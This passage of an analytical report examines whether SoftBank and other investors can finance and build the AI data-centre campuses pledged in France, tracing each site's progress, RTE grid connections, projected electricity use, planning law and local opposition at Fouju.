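France is also competing with much bigger American plans for SoftBank's money. SoftBank's campus in Pike County, Ohio, could cost up to $500 billion and draw 10 GW. Paying for only a tenth of that campus would cost SoftBank roughly as much as the entire first phase in France. (SoftBank said that the equipment loss had nothing to do with the Ohio campus.) It is also a lead partner in Stargate, another $500 billion plan. Nobody expects SoftBank to pay these sums alone, but its share of each project comes from the same assets, and if it has to choose, it may well put Ohio before Bosquel.

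### SoftBank's record

SoftBank has a better record of buying things than of building them. In December 2024, Son promised Donald Trump that SoftBank would invest $100 billion in the United States over four years. Between April 2025 and October 2026, it put $62.4 billion into OpenAI, $6.5 billion into the chip designer Ampere, $3.1 billion into DigitalBridge and $2 billion into the chipmaker Intel. Together with the power equipment, that makes about $83 billion, so Son has largely kept the financial part of his promise.

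SoftBank's energy projects went much worse. In 2015, it and two partners promised about $20 billion for 20 GW of solar power in India. The business had 1.4 GW in operation and about 3.6 GW under construction when SoftBank agreed to sell it to the Indian company Adani Green Energy in May 2021. In March 2018, Son signed a memorandum with Saudi Arabia for a $200 billion plan to build 200 GW of solar power by 2030. About six months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Saudis had shelved the plan.

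Stargate falls in between. When Son, Altman and Trump announced it in January 2025, the partners said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately, and SoftBank took financial responsibility. Six months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the new company had not completed a single data-centre deal. The project then sped up, and by September 2025 the first site, at Abilene in Texas, was partly running and the partners had announced five more. But OpenAI's main partner at Abilene was Oracle, the American software and cloud company. SoftBank was developing only two of the five new sites, and those two were meant to reach 1.5 GW within 18 months.

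The French plan resembles the Indian solar farms more than the purchase of OpenAI shares. To buy shares, SoftBank needs money and a willing seller. In France it also needs land, permits, grid connections, builders and customers. After six years, the Indian solar business had built or was building only a quarter of its promised capacity. This is a small sample, and AI data centres have richer customers than Indian solar farms did, but it is still a reason to expect less than 3.1 GW in France by 2031.

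### How an AI slump would reach Dunkirk

If demand for computing fell after a hyperscaler had signed a lease, the hyperscaler would still owe the rent and the lenders would probably finish paying for the site. If demand fell before then, the hyperscaler could decline to sign, the lenders would stay away, and SoftBank would have to choose between paying for an empty building and waiting. As far as anyone outside the negotiations knows, no hyperscaler has signed a lease for any of the 5 GW. The last 1.9 GW, which has no named sites, is the easiest part for SoftBank to drop.

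A fall in share prices could weaken SoftBank's ability to pay even if tenants still wanted the data centres. In June, Arm made up 60% of the value of SoftBank's holdings, and the fund that holds most of its OpenAI stake made up another 23%. Arm's share price fell from $354.57 on 30 June to $274.58 on 5 August. That fall and a stronger yen helped cut SoftBank's net asset value by ¥14 trillion in five weeks, more than the cost of the whole French plan. SoftBank was still well within its limits. After October's payment to OpenAI, a further fall of roughly 29% in the value of its holdings would take it to the 25% ratio.

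SoftBank's margin loans, loans secured on shares, could turn such a fall into a demand for cash. SoftBank says that if the price of the pledged shares drops below a set level, it has to provide more collateral or repay early. The lenders have no claim on the rest of SoftBank, so it could in principle let them keep the shares. But it would be very reluctant to lose shares in Arm, its most valuable asset, and would probably use cash it might otherwise have spent on new data centres. A margin call isn't close, though. In June the Arm loan was ¥3.2 trillion, against a total stake worth ¥53.1 trillion.

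SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is harder to value because the shares have no daily market price. SoftBank paid $54.6 billion for the stake and valued it at $99.6 billion at the end of September, and it had not changed the valuation since March. If OpenAI later sold shares at a much lower price, SoftBank would lose tens of billions of dollars on paper and could find it harder to borrow against the stake again. If OpenAI were also a tenant in France, its ability to pay the rent would be in doubt at the same time. A lease with Microsoft or Google would be safer, since neither depends on AI alone for its income.

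### One site at a time

The best argument that SoftBank can pay is that it doesn't have to raise €45 billion at once. At the average price of the first phase, the 400 MW data centre at Bouchain would cost about €5.8 billion. SoftBank's 20% would be less than €1.2 billion, about a third of what it lost on the American power equipment. It could open Bouchain, show lenders the rental income and borrow for the next site.

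SoftBank is also better able to pay than it was in the spring. It has finished paying the $30 billion it promised OpenAI in February, in three instalments that were each nearly as large as the €9 billion in the example above. SoftBank and its subsidiaries raised ¥17.2 trillion in the six months to September, twice the cost of the first phase, although much of that replaced older debt. SoftBank also now owns DigitalBridge, which specialises in investing in data centres and telecoms towers and might bring in outside investors to share the cost.

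Rising demand for AI chips has helped too. SoftBank agreed to buy Intel shares for $2 billion in August 2025, and by June 2026 they were worth $12.1 billion, a rise SoftBank attributes to expectations of higher demand for processors. In September it raised $7.35 billion by agreeing to sell the whole stake later, enough to cover most of a 20% share of the French first phase.

Nebius is already raising money in stages for its site at Béthune, in the same region. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that the company raised another €250 million in October, about 3% of the expected €8 billion cost, and planned to open the site at the end of 2026. SoftBank's first phase is 13 times as large, but the two projects are more comparable than that suggests if SoftBank finances each site separately. The drawback for France is that SoftBank could then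 stop after any site, and Macron's successor might not find out until late in the decade how much of the 3.1 GW is coming.

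## How much of what was pledged has been built?

Very little has been built so far. As of early December 2026, none of the big new campuses that investors promised at the AI Action Summit 22 months earlier appears to have any computers running. Campus IA, the Emirati-backed project at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris, is the furthest along, with a grid contract, permits and work under way since September. Fluidstack has cancelled its site. SoftBank made its pledge only at the end of May and may not yet have secured the land at two of its three sites.

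### From announcement to running data centre

A project passes through roughly six stages between the press conference and the first customer:

1. The developer secures a site, by buying or renting land or by winning a tender for it.
2. It signs a grid contract with RTE.
3. It gets its permits, which for a large site in France means both a building permit and environmental authorisations.
4. It closes its financing, meaning that owners and lenders have signed for the money.
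5. It starts construction.
6. RTE switches on the power, usually in steps, and the tenants' computers start running.

Companies don't always go through these in order. They also rarely announce that they have closed their financing, so outsiders often have to guess.

An ordinary grid connection agreement is fairly strong evidence that a developer will build, while reserved capacity is only weak evidence. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described the process in the July 2026 report of its inquiry into digital dependence. A developer first signs a "technical and financial proposal", which reserves capacity and commits the developer to paying for studies. The project is serious by then, but the developer can still drop it for lack of customers. By the time the developer signs a connection agreement, it usually has its permits, any court challenges are over,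 and it has paid RTE about 30% of the cost of the connection.

### Campus IA at Fouju

In May 2025 MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia promised a campus near Paris with 1.4 GW of capacity by 2030. They put the first phase at €8.5 billion and wanted it running in 2028. The best record of what has happened since is *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a calendar kept by Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the group of local councils that includes Fouju.

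The partners held a public consultation in the autumn of 2025 and signed their grid contract on 26 January 2026. They received the environmental authorisations on 29 July and the building permit for the first phase on 28 August. The councils say work began in September, and they expect three data centres, a training building and the substation to open in early 2028. However, in the same calendar, the phase-one works are scheduled for 2027 to 2028, and archaeologists were due to keep digging on 15 hectares until the end of 2026. The September work was therefore probably ground preparation. In a euradio report of 10 November, *Le plus grand datacenter d’Europe sur les terres agricoles de Seine-et-Marne*, the journalist Brice Andlauer found that the site was replacing farmland.

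In its 2026 Choose France press kit, dated 1 June, the government described the Fouju campus as "currently under construction", nearly three months before the building permit. On 5 June, an AFP reporter in the village still called it a "planned facility" in Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The government had some grounds for its description, as Campus IA had just hired the French construction group Eiffage to build the substation and shared infrastructure. The contract is worth more than €120 million, according to Eiffage's *Campus AI enters the implementation phase* (2026), but that is only 1.4% of the value of the first phase.

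The grid contract covers half of the 1.4 GW originally promised for 2030. RTE (2026) agreed to provide 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. It will design the connection so that the campus can eventually draw 1,400 MW, but it has not set a date for that.

Fouju was also the first project to use RTE's fast-track procedure, which the government announced at the AI summit for a small number of sites suited to very large users. Campus IA signed its contract six months before it had its permits. A fast-track contract is therefore weaker evidence of a project's maturity than the ordinary agreement the Assemblée nationale described.

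The financing is less clear, and the councils' calendar has no entry for it. Mistral agreed in June to take up to 200 MW, which would fill most of the first 240 MW, and lenders want to see a tenant. But the National Assembly inquiry found that Campus IA will prepare the land, permits and grid connection, then sell plots to data-centre developers. The inquiry did not yet know who those developers would be, although Khazna, an Emirati operator, was the favourite to build the first phase. Whoever builds that phase would presumably have to raise most of the €8.5 billion.

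Opponents had filed six legal challenges by 23 October, according to Blot's *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*. In France, a challenge doesn't stop work by itself, but a bank may prefer to wait for the ruling before lending.

### Brookfield at Cambrai and Escaudain

Brookfield originally pledged €20 billion by 2030, including €15 billion for new data centres, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Canada’s Brookfield to pour €20bil into French AI infrastructure* (2025). The flagship site was to be a former air base at Cambrai. The government said in its 2025 Choose France press kit that work there would start in 2026, with at least 300 MW in the short term and up to 1 GW later. DC Byte, which tracks the industry, expected the first phase to open between late 2027 and early 2028.

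There is little sign that the project is still on that timetable. Data Center Map's *DATA4 Cambrai*, an online directory entry, still listed the site as "Planned" in June 2026. A trade report from the same month, reposted by BeBeez, said only that Brookfield's subsidiary Data4 "could" develop a campus at Cambrai. Neither is strong evidence, since directories lag behind events and a journalist may write "could" out of habit. But the trade press would probably have reported construction on a €10 billion site.

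The Escaudain project, about 20 kilometres away, has overtaken it. The local authority chose Data4 and a construction firm, BT Immo, in December 2025. Data4 still had to carry out a feasibility study then, and the data centre was to be running by 2030 if the project went ahead, according to Baxtel's *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France*. On 12 June 2026 Data4 (2026) "confirmed the launch" of the €5 billion campus. That could mean anything from an announcement to the start of construction, but Data4 wrote about the site in the future tense, so the project probably has little more than a secured site so far.

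Brookfield is still more likely to build what it pledged than most of the others. In 2023 it bought Data4, which already runs more than 30 data centres in six European countries, so Brookfield's interest in building another is probably real. But it could easily build Escaudain without building Cambrai, the larger of the two projects.

### Fluidstack and the site it left behind

In February 2025, Fluidstack pledged to build a 1 GW supercomputer in France. Two French ministers signed the memorandum of understanding, according to the company's press release, published by Silicon Canals as *Fluidstack to Build 1GW AI Supercomputer in France*. Local authorities then chose the company to build at Bosquel, south of Amiens, but it withdrew in March 2026 without getting any further. Baxtel's *Fluidstack* lists the project as cancelled before construction.

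The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Fluidstack was turning to the United States after winning several larger contracts. The company also left a second project, south of Paris, that was linked to Mistral. This explanation is uncomfortable for the government because Fluidstack left for better offers, not over a permit or power line that France could have fixed, and any of the other investors could get such offers too.

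Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)* describes 33 hectares that a developer could use immediately, with 240 MW of power within two years and up to 1.4 GW in the long run. About ten weeks after the news of Fluidstack's withdrawal, SoftBank and Sesterce announced that they had won the councils' reopened tender. The failed pledge therefore delayed Bosquel by about a year, but SoftBank is a much richer company than Fluidstack.

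It also means that the government's headline totals count the same site twice, although at most one of the two projects planned there will be built. The €109 billion total of February 2025 includes Fluidstack's €10 billion project. The €93 billion total of June 2026 includes SoftBank's gigawatt at Bosquel, which would cost about €14.5 billion at the average price per gigawatt of SoftBank's first phase.

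### SoftBank's three sites

Bosquel is the most advanced of the three because the joint venture with Sesterce has already won the site (press release in StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026*, 2026). The venture still has to get permits and raise the money.

At Bouchain, EDF called SoftBank "Preferred Bidder No. 1", which suggests it is keeping at least one other bidder in reserve. SoftBank would build under a construction lease, and EDF would still own the land. Data Center Map's *SoftBank Bouchain* listed the project as "Planned" in June.

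Dunkirk is the largest site and has the vaguest plans. When the government listed it in January as a fast-track site, it promised only that the grid could supply more than 700 MW there within three to four years, while SoftBank needs about 1.7 GW. SoftBank's partnership with Schneider Electric at the port is for a factory that would make prefabricated data-centre modules and employ 350 people. Either the factory or the data centre could open without the other, so news of one shouldn't count as progress on the other.

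According to RTE figures in the National Assembly inquiry report, developers had reserved 2.9 GW in Hauts-de-France, less than SoftBank wants for its own three sites. In the Nord department, they had reserved 1.34 GW, while the projects at Dunkirk, Bouchain and Escaudain would need about 2.8 GW. Almost none of the regional total was in the Somme, where Bosquel is. The data seem to date from the spring, before SoftBank's announcement, and RTE may hold power for a fast-track site without counting it as reserved by a developer. The figures suggest that SoftBank had reserved little or none of the power it needs when Macron called the first three gigawatts "sure and firm", though they don't rule out its getting that power.

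In November, SoftBank obtained fast-track status for 1.3 GW, which does not match the announced capacity of any of its three sites. The company does not appear to have started building at any of them.

### Projects that were already moving

The American company Digital Realty was further ahead in May 2025 than Brookfield was a year later. It had already started work on a €300 million data centre in Marseille and had a building permit for a €2 billion campus at Dugny, north of Paris. In May 2026 its French head, Fabrice Coquio, told the National Assembly inquiry that the Marseille site would employ 400 to 450 construction workers for two years. However, the pledges that companies keep most promptly are often for projects they had already started. Digital Realty was already a large operator in Marseille and might well have built there without the summit.

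Nebius may be the first of the large investors to open a data centre. It is converting an old Bridgestone tyre factory at Béthune and in October still planned to open the site by the end of 2026. In May 2025, Prologis had secured 184 MW of the 584 MW it wants near Paris, and it doesn't expect to finish until 2035.

None of the projects in the table had any power running at the date shown, as far as public sources reveal.

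| Project | Promised | Stage reached | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus IA, Fouju | €8.5 billion first phase; 1.4 GW in all | Grid contract and permits; early works | November 2026 |
| MGX and Bpifrance, second campus | about €7.5 billion | No site announced | June 2026 |
| Brookfield, Cambrai | over €10 billion; up to 1 GW | Site identified | June 2026 |
| Brookfield, Escaudain | €5 billion; 0.7 GW | Site secured | June 2026 |
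| Fluidstack, Bosquel | €10 billion; 1 GW | Cancelled | March 2026 |
| SoftBank and Sesterce, Bosquel | 1 GW | Site awarded | June 2026 |
| SoftBank, Dunkirk | about 1.7 GW | Site named | June 2026 |
| SoftBank, Bouchain | 0.4 GW | Preferred bidder | June 2026 |
| Nebius, Béthune | over €8 billion; 0.24 GW | Opening planned for end of 2026 | October 2026 |
| Digital Realty, Marseille | €0.3 billion | Under construction | May 2026 |
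| Digital Realty, Dugny | €2 billion | Building permit | May 2025 |
| Prologis, Paris region | about €5.4 billion; 0.58 GW | 0.18 GW secured | May 2025 |

The table leaves out Amazon, Equinix and others whose pledges are hard to track from outside. A company that already runs data centres can spend a billion euros expanding them without anyone reporting a new campus, so total spending so far is probably higher than the table shows.

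### The government's count

The government published a progress report on 30 January 2026, after Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, had met with the developers. According to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), officials had identified 63 suitable sites, up from 35 a year earlier, and developers had secured 26 of them. Of 13 companies that had made pledges at the AI summit or at Choose France events, "more than 75%" had secured a site or were in the process of doing so.

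That means at least ten of the 13, but the count combines companies that have a site with companies that are still looking for one, and having a site is only the first of the six stages. The count also soon became outdated. The ministry said that three of its five fast-track sites had found a developer. These were presumably Fouju, Escaudain and Bosquel, and Fluidstack's withdrawal from Bosquel became public seven weeks later.

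According to the ministry, developers were looking for 28.6 GW of power in total. About a fifth of that, 5.8 GW, had both a site and some commitment on a grid connection. The ministry gave no figure for capacity under construction or in service.

### What is running in France

The best source on how much has been built is the National Assembly inquiry, which obtained RTE's records of connection requests. France has 352 data centres in service, 70% of them in the Paris region. Most are small enough to use the local distribution network. Only eight connect directly to RTE's high-voltage grid, which serves sites above 40 MW, and their connections total 612 MW.

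SoftBank's first phase alone would be five times as large as all the big data centres now connected to RTE's grid combined. The 2026 summit's pledges together are meant to add about 10 GW, as Chang reported, or sixteen times as much as those connected centres.

Even the 612 MW overstates what is running, because it is the maximum the eight connections can supply. Data centres on RTE's grid consumed about 1 terawatt-hour in 2025, an average of 114 MW, which is less than a fifth of that maximum. Operators fill their halls gradually and keep some spare capacity. When Fouju gets its first 240 MW in late 2027, it will probably also use only part of that power initially.

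Another 1,200 MW, spread across seven projects, is under construction or at an advanced stage, which the inquiry defines as having a signed connection agreement. Property or logistics companies are behind two of the projects, and data-centre specialists are behind the other five, three from outside Europe and two French. If all seven are completed, France will have about three times as much large data-centre capacity as it does now. These projects are the strongest evidence that the boom goes beyond announcements, although their combined capacity is only about a quarter of what SoftBank alone has promised.

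Developers have reserved 14,922 MW for projects at an earlier stage, but RTE, the company that has to build the power lines, doesn't expect them to build all of it. In its forecasts to 2030, RTE assumes that about 60% of the large projects with a secured connection will go ahead if France decarbonises quickly, and only about 30% of those that have requested one if France decarbonises slowly. These are planning assumptions, not measured completion rates.

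The inquiry grouped its figures to protect commercial secrets, so nobody outside RTE can say which pledges are among the seven advanced projects. The 1,200 MW is also not directly comparable with the ministry's 5.8 GW. The ministry accepted looser commitments on grid connections, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Is it too early to judge?

Le Hénanff argued in January that the projects were "progressively" taking shape and that the government had made concrete advances in less than a year. Even eighteen months is early for projects of this size. The eight large data centres already on RTE's grid waited an average of four to five years to be connected, with two or three years spent on paperwork and eighteen months to two years on RTE's construction work.

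By that standard, Fouju is doing well. It got its building permit less than nineteen months after the French and Emirati presidents announced their partnership, and the first power will arrive in under three years if RTE keeps to its contract. The fast track seems to be working, at least for a project in which the state's investment bank is a shareholder. Only Nebius promised running computers by December 2026, so critics who point to their absence are asking the other developers for something they did not promise by that date.

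Fouju should have 700 MW almost five years after its announcement. If SoftBank's Dunkirk and Bosquel sites each matched that pace and Bouchain got its full 400 MW, SoftBank would have about 1.8 GW of grid power in the spring of 2031, compared with the 3.1 GW it has promised. Bosquel might go faster, since Fluidstack and the local councils had already done some of the groundwork. But to deliver the whole first phase on time, SoftBank would have to move much faster than Fouju, the government's best example.

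### The missing completion record

It is reasonable to allow more time for the AI campuses, but not for the older Choose France pledges. Companies made 94 of these pledges between 2018 and 2022, worth €18.9 billion, and most of the projects should have opened or failed by now.

The French Foreign Ministry wrote that the 2026 summit was meant to "tangibly demonstrate what this attractiveness produces". But the tally in the 2026 Choose France press kit, under a heading about concrete results, lists announcements and amounts for each year, with no column for projects completed, delayed or abandoned. Macron said the €87 billion was "confirmed, delivered". That may be largely true of the early years, but it can't be true of the whole sum, which includes €8.5 billion for Fouju and more than €10 billion for Cambrai.

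The government does seem to keep track of individual projects. Besides GlobalFoundries, four companies on the 2025 map of past announcements are missing from the 2026 one: Loop Industries, a Canadian plastics recycler; Skeleton Technologies, an Estonian energy-storage company; TransPod, a Canadian developer of high-speed transport; and Equinix, an American data-centre operator. The government gave no reasons, and a missing name doesn't prove that a project failed. Equinix, for example, still runs a large data centre at Argenteuil. But whoever chose which names to remove presumably knows which of the other projects have opened.

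## Can the grid, the planning system and local opinion support the projects?

France probably has enough electricity for the data centres that developers will finish by the early 2030s, but getting it to particular sites by the promised dates will be harder. The official forecasts are reassuring partly because RTE expects many projects to fail and the rest to run far below capacity, which is not what Macron promised. Planning law now favours developers, so local opponents have a better chance of delaying a large site than of stopping it.

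### How a large site gets its power

A developer first asks RTE what a connection would cost and how long it would take. Once the developer has reserved capacity, RTE designs the lines and the substation, and the two sides sign a connection agreement. The process ends with an operating agreement and a grid-access contract, according to RTE's *Procédure de traitement des demandes de raccordement des installations de consommation d'électricité* (2024).

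RTE handles connection requests on a first-come, first-served basis, so developers have good reason to apply early. According to *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (Chatelain, 2026), the report of the National Assembly inquiry, the earliest applicants can use existing lines, which makes their connections quicker and cheaper. Later applicants may have to wait for RTE to build new ones.

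The fast track is for sites above 400 MW near the 400-kilovolt network, the highest voltage in France. The government picks the site and asks RTE to reserve power for it, often before anyone has chosen a developer. CRE's *Délibération N°2025-120* (2025), the energy regulator's decision approving the scheme, sets out the next steps.

| Step | What the developer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
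| RTE holds power for the site | Compete for the land, if there is a tender | 9 months, plus 3 if the choice is still open |
| Connection commitment | Provide a bank guarantee and pay 30% of the connection costs | None stated |
| Building permit | Send the permit to RTE | At most 16 months after signing the commitment |
| Connection agreement | Pay a further 60% | After the permit |
| Power available | Pay the balance | 3 to 4 years for the whole connection |

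RTE promises these sites their full power before it finishes reinforcing the grid around them. Until then, it may have to run the network at a higher cost, and it charges the developer for the extra cost.

Five sites have this status: Fouju, Bosquel, Dunkirk, Escaudain and an old EDF power station at Montereau, which has gone to a subsidiary of Iliad. If SoftBank signed its connection commitment when it obtained fast-track status for 1.3 GW on 10 November, it has until March 2028 to get a building permit, and RTE should deliver the power between late 2029 and late 2030. That would be in time for SoftBank's 2031 target but could be too late for Macron's target of finishing the sites by mid-2030. The other 1.8 GW of the first phase would still have no known connection date.

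### Do unused reservations lapse?

Under the fast-track rules, if a developer misses the deadline for its building permit, RTE sends a formal warning and then ends the project. The capacity goes back to other users unless the government asks RTE to keep it for a new developer. The government would want that option when a developer leaves a site, as Fluidstack left Bosquel in March. Bosquel was still on the fast track when SoftBank won it. CRE has also told RTE to allow for permits that arrive late through no fault of the developer.

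Ordinary reservations seem to be harder to clear. *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions de la transition numérique* (2026), a report by the consultancy Sia Partners, describes developers who reserve more power than they need and apply before deciding whether to invest. Loupia's *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (2026) reports that the Paris region's planning agency has found "phantom projects" that can clog RTE's queue. In early 2026 RTE consulted the industry on replacing "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", which suggests that idle reservations do not lapse quickly by themselves.

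The reserved total has meanwhile grown much faster than what has been built. It rose from about 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), a news article on the work of the Shift Project, a French energy and climate think tank. The inquiry's figures from the spring put the total at 14.9 GW, of which developers had reserved more than half in 2025.

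These counts do not quite match. The inquiry's yearly figures add up to 4.1 GW at the end of 2024 and 11.9 GW at the end of 2025, less than the Shift Project's totals. Sia Partners, citing RTE, reported 4.5 GW already signed by September 2024. The inquiry's table probably leaves out older reservations that have since lapsed or become connection agreements. If so, part of the apparent 6 GW jump between the spring and October comes from different ways of counting.

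Chatelain, a Green member of parliament, points out that the 14.9 GW reserved is 24% of the capacity of France's nuclear fleet (61.4 GW). On the same basis, 21 GW would be 34%. The comparison is not very informative, because a reservation is the most a site may draw, and companies that do not run data centres themselves hold more than 9 GW of the 14.9 GW. Many of these companies will build only if they find a customer.

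### How much electricity would they use?

At full load all year, the 3.1 GW first phase of SoftBank's project would use about 27 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. France used 451 TWh in 2025, according to RTE, so the first phase alone would use the equivalent of 6% of that. All French data centres on dedicated sites used 4.3 TWh in 2024, up 7% in a year, according to the official count, SDES's *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026).

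RTE expects these dedicated data centres to use between 21 and 32 TWh in 2035. Autorité de la concurrence (2025), the French competition authority, gives a similar range of 19 to 28 TWh, close to 4% of national consumption. Even in RTE's higher scenario, consumption grows by 28 TWh. SoftBank's first phase at full load would leave about 1 TWh of that growth for Fouju, Cambrai, Escaudain, Béthune and all other sites.

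RTE avoids this problem by combining the 60% completion rate of its faster scenario with the assumption that by 2030 data centres will draw on average only 20% of the power installed for them. Applied to the 14.9 GW of reservations, these assumptions reduce a theoretical 131 TWh to 15.7 TWh, the inquiry's figure for 2033. SoftBank's 3.1 GW would use about 5.4 TWh at a 20% load.

The 20% figure has some support. The large data centres already on RTE's grid draw slightly less than that, and The Shift Project (2025) expected the connections RTE had approved by then to reach full capacity only around 2035. But AI sites may run at higher loads than older ones. A tenant that has spent billions of euros on chips loses money whenever they are idle and will want to use them before they become obsolete. At an average load of 60%, SoftBank's first phase would use about 16 TWh, more than half of the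 growth in RTE's higher scenario.

Macron's promise is hard to reconcile with RTE's forecast. If companies delivered the roughly 10 GW pledged at Choose France in 2026 on time and ran it at 60% of capacity, the data centres would use 53 TWh a year, far above RTE's total for all dedicated data centres in 2035. Either a good part of the capacity will not exist by then, or much of it will be idle, or RTE will have to raise its forecast.

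The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), published on 26 November, includes a high scenario in which developers complete most of the projects that now have a right to a connection. Data centres in that scenario use 80 TWh in 2035 and 120 TWh in 2050, compared with RTE's long-term figure of around 50 TWh in 2050. The scenario is a useful warning about what would happen if the government got the data centres it wants, but it looks too high as a forecast, given how few of the announced campuses have got beyond early works.

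### Does nuclear power settle the matter?

For the next few years, Macron is right that France has enough electricity nationally. The 27 TWh for SoftBank's first phase is 30% of the 90 TWh of exports he cited in February 2025. French demand has also fallen, from 475–480 TWh a year in the 2010s to around 450 TWh, according to RTE's *Bilan prévisionnel 2025* (2025). Running SoftBank's first phase at full capacity would only return consumption to its level of a decade ago.

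After that, it depends on how quickly the rest of the economy switches from oil and gas to electricity. If it does switch, as the government wants, the surplus could disappear by 2035, according to the Shift Project. In the think tank's high scenario, data centres would by then use twice as much power as all of France's electrified transport. It still considers the risk of conflict between uses limited until 2035, provided that renewable energy grows as planned. RTE is more optimistic and expects enough low-carbon power for transport, industry, heating and data centres together, under the assumptions described above.

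Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, was gloomier, telling the inquiry in May that everyone in Europe wanted electricity and there was not enough of it. Mistral needs a great deal of power, so he has an interest in who gets it, but the company is also the kind of customer the plan is supposed to attract.

An annual surplus also hides differences between seasons. A data centre draws power all year, including on cold January evenings, when electric heaters push French demand to its peak. If it draws a steady 3 GW, the system needs another 3 GW of generation or imports at the peak, unless its operator agrees to cut consumption for a few hours.

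The climate argument is weaker than the supply argument. Chatelain puts the carbon intensity of French electricity at 22 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, against an EU average of 179. On those figures, SoftBank's first phase at full load would emit about 0.6 million tonnes a year, compared with 4.9 million for the same load on average EU electricity. But as the Shift Project notes, France's electricity exports earn it money and reduce emissions abroad when they replace fossil fuels. If a data centre at Dunkirk used power that would have gone to Germany, and a German gas plant made up the difference, total emissions would rise by roughly as much as if the data centre were in Germany. France offers a climate advantage only when it has more low-carbon power than it can use or export, or if the data centres pay for new low-carbon plants.

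Few data-centre operators in France have signed long-term nuclear contracts with EDF so far. Data4 was the first, Power Technology reported. Its contract provides 40 MW from EDF's existing reactors for 12 years, or around 230 gigawatt-hours a year. Data4 shares some of the reactors' costs and risks, which helps EDF, but its planned campus at Escaudain alone would have more than 17 times the 40 MW capacity covered by the contract.

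### Where the lines are full

Congestion is a more immediate problem than national supply. RTE told the inquiry that the situation was "rather well under control", partly because data centres tend to be built in big cities while heavy industry is elsewhere. But it acknowledged that the two were competing for connections in the Paris region, in Lorraine and around Valenciennes and Maubeuge, near the Belgian border. SoftBank's site at Bouchain and Data4's at Escaudain, both in the Valenciennes area, would together need 1.1 GW.

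Pressure on the grid is greatest in the Paris region, where developers have reserved 7 GW, nearly half the national total. According to Raby (2026), in *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France*, the regional planning agency expects data centres there to have 6.5 to 8 GW installed by 2040. The existing reservations would already cover most or all of that. Loupia writes that the wait for a connection in the most crowded parts of the region can be nine years, longer than it takes to get the permits and construct the buildings.

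Hauts-de-France makes more sense from this point of view, and so do the sites of old power stations, which usually have strong transmission lines already. EDF was setting up a unit in November to prepare more of its former thermal plants for data centres, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026). At Dunkirk, RTE had begun a four-year rebuilding of the 400-kilovolt network by February 2025, according to its long-term grid plan, *SDDR 2025* (2025). But RTE designed that work for the whole industrial zone, so SoftBank will have to share the new capacity with factories that want to replace coal and gas.

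Because of such conflicts, critics object to reservations even when nobody builds anything. A reservation for a data centre that never opens can still delay a factory's switch to electricity or make it more expensive. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports that the Shift Project has warned this is starting to happen.

The government has little power to put factories ahead of data centres in the queue for grid connections. When at least one project in a local queue faces a wait of more than five years, RTE can refer the queue to the regional prefect, the government's local representative, who sets a new order. *Schéma de principe de la démarche de priorisation des raccordements* (2025), a diagram of the process prepared for a public debate, includes data centres in the queue along with industry, transport and hospitals. But according to Chatelain, the prefect can only rank industrial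 projects against each other and cannot move one ahead of a data centre. The prefect's power to reorder queues expires in spring 2027.

"First ready, first served" would help keep idle projects from delaying others. But it might help the richest companies most, since they can buy land and prepare permit applications faster, and Chatelain fears it would strengthen the hyperscalers. She would rather the government favoured some users over others. UFE, the electricity industry's trade body, opposes ranking customers by type, with narrow exceptions for essential services and special procedures such as the fast track. Neutral rules are easier to defend in court, but they don't give a steelworks priority over an empty server hall.

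### Planning law

Large data centres can now qualify as "projects of major national interest", a status France created in 2023 for big industrial sites. Once the government designates a project by decree, it can issue the building permit in place of the mayor and change local planning rules that would block it. The developer still needs environmental authorisations, and the status does not add grid capacity.

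Article 35 of a law on simplifying economic life extended the status to data centres. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the National Assembly inquiry, had persuaded the lower house to reserve it for European companies, but a joint committee of the two houses removed that condition. SoftBank, Brookfield and MGX can therefore all apply. Chatelain concludes that the aim was to attract foreign investment rather than to strengthen European sovereignty. That seems right, although limiting the status to European companies would have excluded most of the investors Macron had spent the previous year trying to attract.

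*Rapport Groupe de travail numérique sur l’électrification des usages* (2026), published in May by a working group the government set up, recommends going further, with more fast-track sites, land that is ready to build on, and a lighter approval process in the Paris region. It would also let developers build higher, so that a data centre of a given capacity takes up less land. This might win over a few farmers, but probably not residents who object to seeing the buildings.

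### Local and environmental opposition

Fouju is the clearest example of what residents object to. The regional environmental authority reviewed the project in April 2026 and noted that it would destroy high-yielding farmland. The campus would have 680 cooling units containing about 514 tonnes of a refrigerant classed as a PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. At the expected leakage rate of 3%, about 15 tonnes would escape into the air each year. The authority wanted a proper assessment of the health risk.

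It was also concerned about the 613 backup generators. Chatelain writes that they would have more capacity than all of EDF's fossil-fuel plants in mainland France, 4.6 GW against 4 GW (her report prints the first figure in megawatts, evidently by mistake). This comparison is unfair to the project because the 4.6 GW measures the heat in the fuel the generators burn, while the 4 GW is electrical output. At a typical efficiency of 40%, the generators could produce about 1.8 GW of electricity.

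The generators would normally run only for tests. The worry is that they might all run at once during a long power cut. A data centre at Les Ulis, south of Paris, ran on its generators for 270 hours in November 2020.

None of this stopped the project. The authority's opinion was advisory, and Campus IA received its environmental authorisations three months later, so opponents now have to rely on the courts.

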